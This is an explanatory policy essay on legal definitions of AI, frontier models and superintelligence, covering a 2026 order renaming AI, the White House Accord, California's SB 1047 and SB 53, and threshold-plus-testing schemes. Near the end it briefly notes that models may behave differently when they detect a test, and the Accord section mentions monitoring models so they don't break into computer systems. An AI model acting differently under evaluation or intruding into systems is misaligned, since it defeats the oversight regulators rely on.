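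An executive order cannot change the coverage of a bill that has its own definition. A new definition in section 9401(3) would not change it either, unless the bill borrowed its wording from there. GPT-6 Astra would be as close to meeting the Sanders-Casar definition of superintelligence as it was before 29 September. If S. 2938 became law, the Energy Department would still have to apply the bill's three characteristics, though its staff might use the order's term, "Super Intelligence", when telling Congress how close AI had come to artificial superintelligence.

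State laws that define their own terms, such as California's SB 53, would also keep their scope. Wiley warns that companies may be confused if federal and state terms differ, and that the proposal to Congress could include preemption, by which federal law overrides state law, though the order does not mention it. Overriding the state safety laws would matter far more than changing the name. But Democrats will control both chambers from January, so the administration would need their votes to pass any such legislation.

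### The posts and the SEC

Trump has repeatedly claimed more than the order provides. According to Arnold & Porter, he posted on 8 October that the White House considers anyone who uses "Artificial Intelligence" instead of "Super Intelligence" to be "THE ENEMY", though he named no penalty. On 27 October he complained about *The Wall Street Journal*'s usage and promised that the government would soon be "officially BANNING" the old term "in all relevant documents, and everything else".

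On 28 November, the day Kratsios's proposal was due, Trump criticised the Fox News presenter Shannon Bream for saying "artificial intelligence". Referring to Super Intelligence, he wrote that Paul Atkins, the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), "will soon be making that term mandatory". The Russian state outlet Sputnik, in *Trump Says Term 'Super Intelligence' Will Be Mandatory for Use in US* (2026), took this to mean that everyone in the United States would have to use the term.

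The SEC has no such power; it regulates securities markets, including what public companies tell investors. Neither the SEC nor the White House immediately explained the plan, according to a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026). Maalaimalar found that the SEC had issued no proposed rule or public statement, and added that the September order does not bind independent regulators.

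The SEC can put some pressure on companies. One of its statutes lets it define terms and treat a similar, confusing term as misleading. Its staff could also issue guidance and then question companies that kept writing "AI". A binding requirement would probably need a formal rule and an analysis of its cost to companies. The Straits Times notes that companies could challenge such a requirement as compelled speech under the First Amendment.

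A 2015 precedent would help them. A federal appeals court held that the SEC could not force companies to state that their products had not been found to be "conflict free", a label about minerals from the war in Congo. A compulsory "Super Intelligence" label might be harder to defend, because it could mislead the investors the SEC is supposed to protect. For example, the maker of a spam filter would have to tell investors that it sells Super Intelligence, and some might think it had built a superintelligence. Even if a rule for company filings were valid, it would not apply to Bream.

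### The White House Accord

Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on the same day he signed the order. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

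The Accord sets out four layers of control. A company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and makes sure they don't break into computer systems. An internal team checks that these controls work, an independent outsider audits them, and a board committee oversees the whole arrangement.

If "Super Intelligence" has its official meaning, the Accord's title covers all AI, including spam filters. The subtitle, "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", describes the contents better. The signatories want the four layers at "every company that is training and deploying frontier models". Neither Arnold & Porter's fairly detailed description of the text nor Mondaq's shorter account mentions a definition of "Super Intelligence" or "frontier". If the Accord has no definition, each company can decide which of its models are frontier models, and a firm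 just behind the leaders can't tell whether the signatories meant to include it. Because the wording is "training and deploying", a company that trains a very capable model but never releases it might not be covered.

A missing definition does limited harm while the commitments are voluntary, but the Accord says it may "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. The Accord could have legal consequences before then. Arnold & Porter explain that regulators might sue a signatory for deception if it broke its public promise, and that customers could write the four layers into contracts. A judge might then have to decide whether a particular model was frontier, with no compute threshold or capability test to apply.

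### Why rename AI?

The administration mainly argues that the old name undersells the technology. Trump told the United Nations that "artificial" makes it "sound fake". According to a White House fact sheet quoted by MeriTalk, the new name conveys the "true capabilities" of systems that do more than imitate or automate human intelligence. White House spokesperson Liz Huston said the government should use a name that reflects the technology's "full promise and opportunities".

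This argument has some merit, because "artificial" can mean "fake" as well as "made by people", and a model that finds unknown flaws in a browser has real abilities. But the new name is accurate only for the strongest models. The order applies it to every system that meets a definition from 2021, and most of those systems are not exceptionally good at anything.

Critics object that the name already had a technical meaning. *'Super Intelligence'* (Croxton 2026), an explainer for the defence news site Defense One, describes the change as an attempt to rebrand AI with "an existing term of art". Others think the purpose is to make an unpopular technology more attractive. Hindustan Times cites a Quinnipiac University poll in which 71 per cent of respondents wanted stricter guardrails on AI and 73 per cent would oppose a new data centre in their community. In a Gallup survey cited by The Western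 Journal, the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31 to 39 per cent in a year, and only 9 per cent thought it did more good. Huston's reference to "promise and opportunities" fits this explanation fairly well. It is doubtful that the new name will help, since many people know the word from warnings that superintelligence could kill everyone.

The change might also weaken calls for a ban by making the word ordinary. If Super Intelligence answers questions about passports on America.gov, a proposal to ban superintelligence can sound like a proposal to shut down a government website. An opponent of the Sanders-Casar bill could encourage that misunderstanding with statements that are true as the government uses the term.

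This is an interpretation of the order's likely effect, and there is no good evidence that Trump intended that effect. He did ridicule people who fear that AI will "kill us all" in the speech that introduced the name, and Sanders and Casar had already published a summary of their bill by then. But he had complained about the word "artificial" in July 2025, before any of the texts that would ban superintelligence existed. His polls also suggest that he had no such plan, because someone who wanted to take the word "superintelligence" from the bill's sponsors would presumably have included it as an option.

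## Whether precise definitions help or hinder regulation

A definition is precise if people can tell which cases fall under it. Precision is one of six requirements for legal definitions that Schuett draws from European and American law and from good legislative practice. The table applies all six to the three main kinds of definition.

| Requirement | More than 10²⁶ training operations | Gives novices serious help with a biological weapon | Exceeds humans in most domains |
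|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves out harmless cases | Less well each year | Mostly | Uncertain |
| Includes dangerous cases | Less well each year | Misses other dangers | Misses dangerous specialists |
| Precise | Yes | Only if the law names a test and a score | No |
| Understandable without expertise | Partly | Yes | Apparently, but readers will disagree |
| Easy to apply | Yes, even before training | No, testing is slow and expensive | No |
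| Survives technical change | No | Yes | Yes |

Much of the argument about precision is about the other requirements for a legal definition. A compute threshold is as precise as a definition can be, and people object to it mainly because it matches the danger poorly and soon becomes outdated. By contrast, Schuett found that some existing definitions of AI had lasted for decades but were so vague and broad that he advised legislators not to use the term "AI" to set a law's scope.

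### The case for precision

Precise definitions give people fair notice of what the law requires. The EU's Court of Justice requires rules that let people "ascertain unequivocally what their rights and obligations are", and American courts strike down criminal laws that are too vague for people to know what is prohibited.

A precise threshold also lets outsiders help enforce a law. California's SB 1047, the frontier AI bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required companies that rent out large computing clusters to identify any customer using enough computing power to train a covered model. A cloud company could apply that test because it can measure how much computing power a customer uses, even though it can't tell whether the customer's model will be dangerous.

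Vague wording gives prosecutors too much choice about whom to charge. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* uses the example of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which makes it a crime to access a computer "without authorization". Read literally, the phrase covers anyone who breaks a website's terms of service or reads social media at work against company policy. Prosecutors charged a few people for conduct like this before courts narrowed the law. One appeals court warned that "ubiquitous, seldom-prosecuted crimes invite arbitrary and discriminatory enforcement".

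Nevada had similar trouble defining AI. Its 2011 law on driverless cars, the first in the United States, defined artificial intelligence as the use of computers to let a machine "duplicate or mimic the behavior of human beings". Commentators soon noticed that the law covered ordinary new cars with automatic collision avoidance. The legislature had to repeal it and pass a more detailed definition.

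International agreements need precision even more, because no court can force a government to accept its reading of a vague word. But a precise term can leave a gap. In 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to place nuclear weapons "in orbit" around the Earth. The Soviet Union then developed a missile that followed an orbital path but came down before completing a full orbit, so it never counted as "in orbit". The exact wording created this loophole, but it also let negotiators see what they had to fix, and in 1979 the Soviets agreed to a ban that named such missiles.

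### The case against precision

American export controls on supercomputers are the clearest example of a precise threshold becoming outdated. In 1991 the controls covered any computer capable of more than 195 million theoretical operations a second. By the end of 2000 the government had raised the limit six times, to 85 billion, more than 400 times the 1991 figure. By then the speed of a single computer was the wrong thing to measure, because anyone could link ordinary computers into a cluster that outperformed most supercomputers, but the government kept using the measure until 2006.

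Updating the training threshold therefore solves only part of the problem. If a developer can get dangerous abilities from distillation or from more computing at run time, no adjustment will make the threshold a fully reliable indicator of danger.

A definition can also be too specific about the technology. In 1992 Congress, expecting people to copy music onto digital tape, required makers of digital audio recorders to pay royalties. The law's definition excluded recordings on computer hard drives. When record companies sued the maker of an early MP3 player, the court held that the device fell outside the law, even though this reading would "effectively eviscerate the Act".

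Companies sometimes design products to stay just below a legal limit. After the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, Nvidia modified its A100 and H100 chips to comply and sold the new versions there. Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, promised that if a company redesigned a chip around a limit, she would control it "the very next day". The new rule came a year after the original, in October 2023, although it then took effect within a week. It's harder to prove that a developer has kept an AI model under a compute threshold to avoid regulation, because training with less compute also saves money.

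Critics of precision also fear that legislators will spend years arguing over a definition while the technology advances. The history of compute thresholds gives this fear little support. SB 1047 used the 10²⁶ threshold from President Biden's executive order and went from introduction to final passage in under seven months. The fear is more reasonable for superintelligence, which still has no agreed definition six decades after Good's essay. How much a delay matters depends partly on what existing law covers. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) disputes the common belief that rapid technological change requires equally rapid lawmaking. A court can already hold a careless company liable for damage without deciding whether its model is frontier AI. But such cases normally come after the damage, and the disasters that worry legislators may be too large for any company to pay for.

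A precise definition may also give opponents something easy to attack. SB 1047 is the best test of this, because the governor vetoed it largely because of its definition, then signed a law with nearly the same definition.

### California's SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The version that the Senate passed in May covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It also covered a model trained with fewer operations if the developer could reasonably expect it to perform as well as a model trained above that threshold in 2024. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* explains that this alternative was meant to ensure that the law would cover efficient new models.

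After complaints that the bill would stifle innovation, legislators removed the performance test and added a cost test. To be covered, a model now had to exceed 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Changing "or" to "and" reversed how the bill's coverage would change over time. If better algorithms in 2027 let a developer match the performance of a 2024 model trained with 10²⁶ operations, using a third of the compute, the May version would cover the new model but the later version would not.

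In June the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) used the cost test to defend the bill against start-ups' concerns. It wrote that the requirements affected only models costing over $100 million, and that only the legislature could change this figure. It also noted that no model known at the time was advanced enough to be covered. Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill, and its opponents included the California Chamber of Commerce and the technology trade associations TechNet and Chamber of Progress.

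By then most of the dispute was about what developers would have to do. According to Brookings, the start-up investor Y Combinator promoted the claim that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse" of their software. The claim was based on a requirement to certify compliance under penalty of perjury. It was misleading because perjury requires knowingly making a false statement.

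Wiener amended the bill again in August. The table is based on the texts of the bill and on *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, a summary by Calvin, who worked for one of the bill's sponsors.

| Subject | Before August | After August |
|---|---|---|
| Standard of safety | "Reasonable assurance" that a model poses no unreasonable risk | "Reasonable care" |
| False certification | Penalty of perjury | Existing law on false documents |
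| Regulator | A new Frontier Model Division | An existing state agency, with a board to approve its rules |
| Fines | Possible even if nobody was harmed or in danger | Only for harm or an imminent threat |
| Prices | Developers and cloud companies had to publish uniform prices | No requirement |
| Fine-tuned models | Covered from 3 × 10²⁵ operations | Covered only if the fine-tuning also cost over $10 million |

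Only the last row concerns the definition. Silicon Republic's *California amends AI safety bill after Anthropic suggestions* credits Anthropic with the limit on lawsuits before a catastrophe occurs. In July, the company had written that safety frameworks were "a reasonable burden" for any firm able to train a covered model, citing its own framework as evidence. After the amendments, it told Newsom that the bill's benefits likely outweighed its harms, though Fortune (2024) reports that it still worried about overly broad enforcement and reporting.

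The remaining duties were substantial. According to the text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), before training began a developer needed a written safety protocol, protection against theft, and the ability to shut the model down. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as a biological weapon causing mass casualties or a cyberattack on infrastructure causing at least $500 million of damage. An outside auditor would check compliance every year from 2026, and the developer had to report safety incidents within 72 hours. Fines could reach 10 per cent of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and 30 per cent for later ones, which meant $10 million and $30 million for a model just above the cost threshold.

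The Assembly passed the bill 49 to 15, according to Senator Scott Wiener's office (*Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*). The Senate approved the final version 29 to 9, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected first to the bill's definition, which covered only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that this could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and that it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them. He agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and asked experts, including the Stanford professor Fei-Fei Li, to help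 develop "workable guardrails".

Wiener replied that the governor had faulted the bill both for doing too little and for going too far (quoted in TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill*). But Newsom's criticisms are consistent, because a single compute threshold can both cover harmless models and miss dangerous ones. His point about small models was sound, though the performance test that legislators had removed would have covered some of them. His point about high-risk settings was weaker. It suits a law on hiring or medical decisions, but someone who asks a chatbot for help with a nerve agent is dangerous whether or not the chatbot is also used in hospitals.

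### The definition or the duties?

In September 2025, a year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed SB 53, which defines frontier models by the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations but mainly requires developers to publish and report information. SB 53 doesn't cover small specialised models or take account of where a model is used, and it is harder to update than SB 1047 would have been. Newsom signed it despite these limits, which suggests that the definition was not his decisive objection in 2024.

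Other things had changed in the meantime. The experts had given their advice, Congress still had not acted, and models had begun to cross the line. Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* identifies xAI's Grok 3, in February 2025, as the first. SB 53 also gave start-ups more protection by reserving its heaviest duties for companies with revenue above $500 million. One veto and one signature are too few to separate these causes. But the August amendments and Anthropic's change of position also mainly concerned the duties, so the duties probably mattered more.

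The two questions are connected, because a mistake in a definition does more harm when the duties are heavier. A harmless model that fell under SB 1047 would have needed an annual audit and a shutdown system, and its developer would have risked a large fine. Under SB 53, the developer would have to spend some staff time and publish a report. Newsom could reasonably have thought the compute threshold too crude for SB 1047 but good enough for SB 53. Arnold and Bernardo (2025) supported this principle in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, their comments on the experts' draft, arguing that different AI policies need different criteria for inclusion.

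SB 1047 was also less precise than its threshold suggests. A developer could calculate whether the bill covered its model, but the bill then required it to take "reasonable care", which is a standard. Calvin points out that courts use the phrase throughout accident law, but nobody had yet established what it required of a company whose model might help someone make a weapon. SB 53's main duties, such as reporting an incident within 15 days, are much easier to check. California therefore made the law as a whole more precise while hardly changing the definition of a frontier model.

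Newsom's veto supports part of the case against precision, because the compute threshold gave him a respectable technical reason for a decision that probably had more to do with the bill's burdens. But a vaguer definition would hardly have helped Wiener. Start-ups already feared that the bill would cover them, and the $100 million figure was his supporters' best answer to that fear.

### Agreement on a word

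Some people defend loose wording as a way to build a coalition. Someone who fears extinction and someone who fears mass unemployment can both sign a statement against superintelligence without saying exactly which machines to ban. If the organisers had first demanded agreement on a test for superintelligence, they might have lost many signatures.

"Frontier AI" has served a similar purpose. *Legal Considerations* describes a separate legal category for the most advanced AI as one of the few concrete proposals on which industry and government had mostly agreed. They agreed on the category, but the EU, the Biden administration and the AI companies gave it different names and boundaries. The White House Accord went further by apparently leaving "frontier models" undefined.

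The votes on SB 1047 are weak evidence for the theory that vaguer definitions attract more support. The Senate passed the vaguer May version by 32 votes to 1, and nine senators opposed the final text. But the final text was also narrower and imposed lighter duties, which should have won votes. Opposition more likely grew because opponents had spent the summer campaigning against the bill.

A precise number can also keep a coalition together. Maldonado reports that three states and the draft Great American AI Act, a bipartisan proposal in the House of Representatives, have adopted a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. She thinks the number has no strong technical basis, and she may be right, but legislators could agree on it because it was already in use and affected few companies.

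A coalition that agrees on a word but not on its meaning can still pass a law if its members trust whoever will interpret it. Congress did this in 1890 with the Sherman Act, which bans agreements "in restraint of trade" and is still the basis of American competition law. Members of Congress did not have to settle what the phrase meant, because judges would. For AI, the interpreter might be a court, a federal agency or the companies themselves, and people who agree that superintelligence is dangerous may disagree sharply about which of these to trust.

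They may also disagree about what should follow. Brendan Steinhauser shares Sanders's fear of superintelligence but did not find the Sanders-Casar bill measured enough. Because his objection is to the bill's duties, improving the definition would not have won him over, and making it vaguer would only have delayed the disagreement.

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act was a practical compromise. It nominally applied to "AI", but its annexes listed the techniques and high-risk uses that determined its scope. Schuett calls the general term an "empty shell", presumably kept for communication. Campaigners for a ban on superintelligence could take the same approach, using the familiar word in the title and precise tests in the clauses that create crimes. Supporters would then need to read those clauses to know what they were supporting.

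### Powers to update the line

A precise threshold can become outdated, but a legislature can reduce this problem by letting someone else change the threshold. The table compares five ways to do this.

| Power | Who decides | Speed | How companies could influence it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU delegated act | The European Commission, unless the Parliament or the member states' Council objects | Months | Lobby the Commission while it drafts the change |
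| SB 1047's yearly regulation | A state agency, with a board's approval | Once a year | Influence appointments to the board |
| SB 53's yearly recommendation | A state department recommends, but the legislature decides | At least one legislative session | Persuade legislators to ignore the advice |
| S. 2938's replacement definition | The Energy Secretary proposes, but Congress must enact an approving resolution | As slow as passing a law | Block the resolution in either chamber |
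| EU designation of one model | The Commission, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel | Depends on the evidence | Dispute the evidence for each model |

Under the EU's procedure, the Parliament and Council have three months to object to a change, and can extend that by another three. S. 2938 has the slowest procedure, but its testing programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, which limits how long an outdated definition could matter.

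Both quick and slow procedures for updating a definition can favour companies. People often associate quick updating with regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees, and a small agency that depends on those companies for technical advice is certainly at risk. If updating is so slow that nobody can lower an old threshold, developers with efficient methods remain exempt. To keep that exemption, they need only persuade legislators to do nothing.

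SB 1047 tried to guard against regulatory capture with a nine-member board. The governor would have appointed five members, including people from the open-source community and the AI industry, and legislative leaders would have appointed the other four. The bill barred members from having a financial interest in any company the board regulated. But whoever appointed a member could have dismissed them at any time, so the board would have been less protected from political pressure than from company influence.

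Under the bill, the agency would have set a new compute threshold each year from 2027, after considering which models had proved dangerous, but it could not have changed the $100 million cost test. A dangerous model that cost $50 million to train would therefore have been exempt, however low the agency set the compute threshold.

A federal agency in the United States normally has to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and answer them, which takes from several months to several years. White House review of an important rule adds several more months. An agency can skip some of these steps if it has good cause, as the Commerce Department did when it responded to Nvidia's modified chips.

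A federal agency also needs clear authority to set or change a definition. In 2010 the Energy Department defined a "small electric motor" as one with between a quarter and three horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that a motor above one horsepower wasn't small. They lost because the court deferred to the department's interpretation. *Loper Bright* has since ended that deference, so a judge would now decide independently what "small" meant. *Legal Considerations* warns that even explicit permission to change a compute figure might not let an agency switch to a different measure, a change the supercomputer controls needed by the late 1990s.

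Designation by experts avoids some of these problems, because officials decide about one model at a time and can use any relevant evidence, but it has drawbacks. The Institute for Law & AI considers the Federal Select Agent Program, which oversees American laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens, as a possible template for AI regulation. The institute notes that the program's inspectors are often not independent of the laboratories they inspect, and that inspections are slow. Experts also can't designate a model they don't know exists. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) proposes a registration system for frontier models, as part of the basic infrastructure a government needs before it can write and apply good rules.

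Officials could also list what is already known and treat everything else as new. Under American toxic substances law, the Environmental Protection Agency keeps an inventory of chemicals already made in the country, and any chemical not on it counts as new and needs the agency's attention. *Legal Considerations* suggests that an AI law could similarly define frontier models as those that regulators do not yet understand. A model would leave the category once regulators had studied it enough. This definition would not go out of date, but someone would have to decide how much understanding was enough, and developers would want a quick decision.

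### A filter with two stages

Heim and Koessler recommend using compute only as a first filter. A numerical example shows what a law could gain by doing this and applying heavy duties only to models that then fail a test.

Suppose developers release 1,000 models in a year, 40 of them dangerous. Of the 1,000, 200 are trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including 20 dangerous ones. A lower threshold of 10²⁵ would cover 500 models, including 30 dangerous ones. Full safety duties cost $5 million per model, and testing whether a model is dangerous costs $500,000. The test identifies 90 per cent of dangerous models but also wrongly flags 10 per cent of harmless ones. Most of these numbers are invented, though Maldonado cites an Epoch AI projection of more than 200 notable models above 10²⁶ by 2030.

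| Scheme | Models under full duties | Harmless models among them | Dangerous models missed | Cost of duties and tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full duties above 10²⁶ | 200 | 180 | 20 | $1,000 million |
| Tests above 10²⁶, then duties | 36 | 18 | 22 | $280 million |
| Full duties above 10²⁵ | 500 | 470 | 10 | $2,500 million |
| Tests above 10²⁵, then duties | 74 | 47 | 13 | $620 million |

In the last row, the test correctly flags 27 of the 30 dangerous models above the line and wrongly flags 47 of the 470 harmless ones, so full duties apply to 74 models. The law misses the three dangerous models that passed the test and the ten below the line.

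Adding tests without moving the threshold makes the law cheaper but slightly less safe. The number of dangerous models missed rises from 20 to 22, because a test can only exempt models that are already above the threshold. Safety improves when the savings are used to lower the threshold. Testing models above 10²⁵ misses seven fewer dangerous models than imposing full duties on models above 10²⁶, and costs $380 million less.

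Whether this scheme is the best depends on how much damage a missed model does. If the average is $100 million, the scheme's total cost, including damage, is $1,920 million, the lowest of the four. Full duties above 10²⁵ would miss three fewer dangerous models but cost an extra $1,880 million before damage is counted, which is worthwhile only if each missed model does more than about $627 million of damage on average. A legislator who expects missed models to cause disasters on the scale that SB 1047 was written for might prefer the simple 10²⁵ threshold, despite its 470 needless burdens.

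The result also depends heavily on how well the test works. If the test found only half of the dangerous models above 10²⁵, the last scheme would miss 25 dangerous models in total, five more than the simple line at 10²⁶ with no tests. In this example, the test has to find more than two-thirds of the dangerous models above 10²⁵ to do better than that line. Regulators can't assume it will if developers run the tests themselves or if models behave differently when they detect a test.

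Regulators also need to notice when a filter stops working. Issues in Science and Technology's *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* argues that replacing each failed test with a better one is not enough, and that oversight systems should detect when their measurements are becoming unreliable. Regulators could do this by testing a random sample of the exempt models. In the example, 10 of the 500 models below 10²⁵ are dangerous, so a sample of 50 would contain one dangerous model on average and cost $25 million to test. If better algorithms raised the number of dangerous models below the line to 50, a sample of the same size would contain about five. The regulator would then have evidence that the threshold was too high, and could lower it without waiting for an exempt model to cause a disaster.
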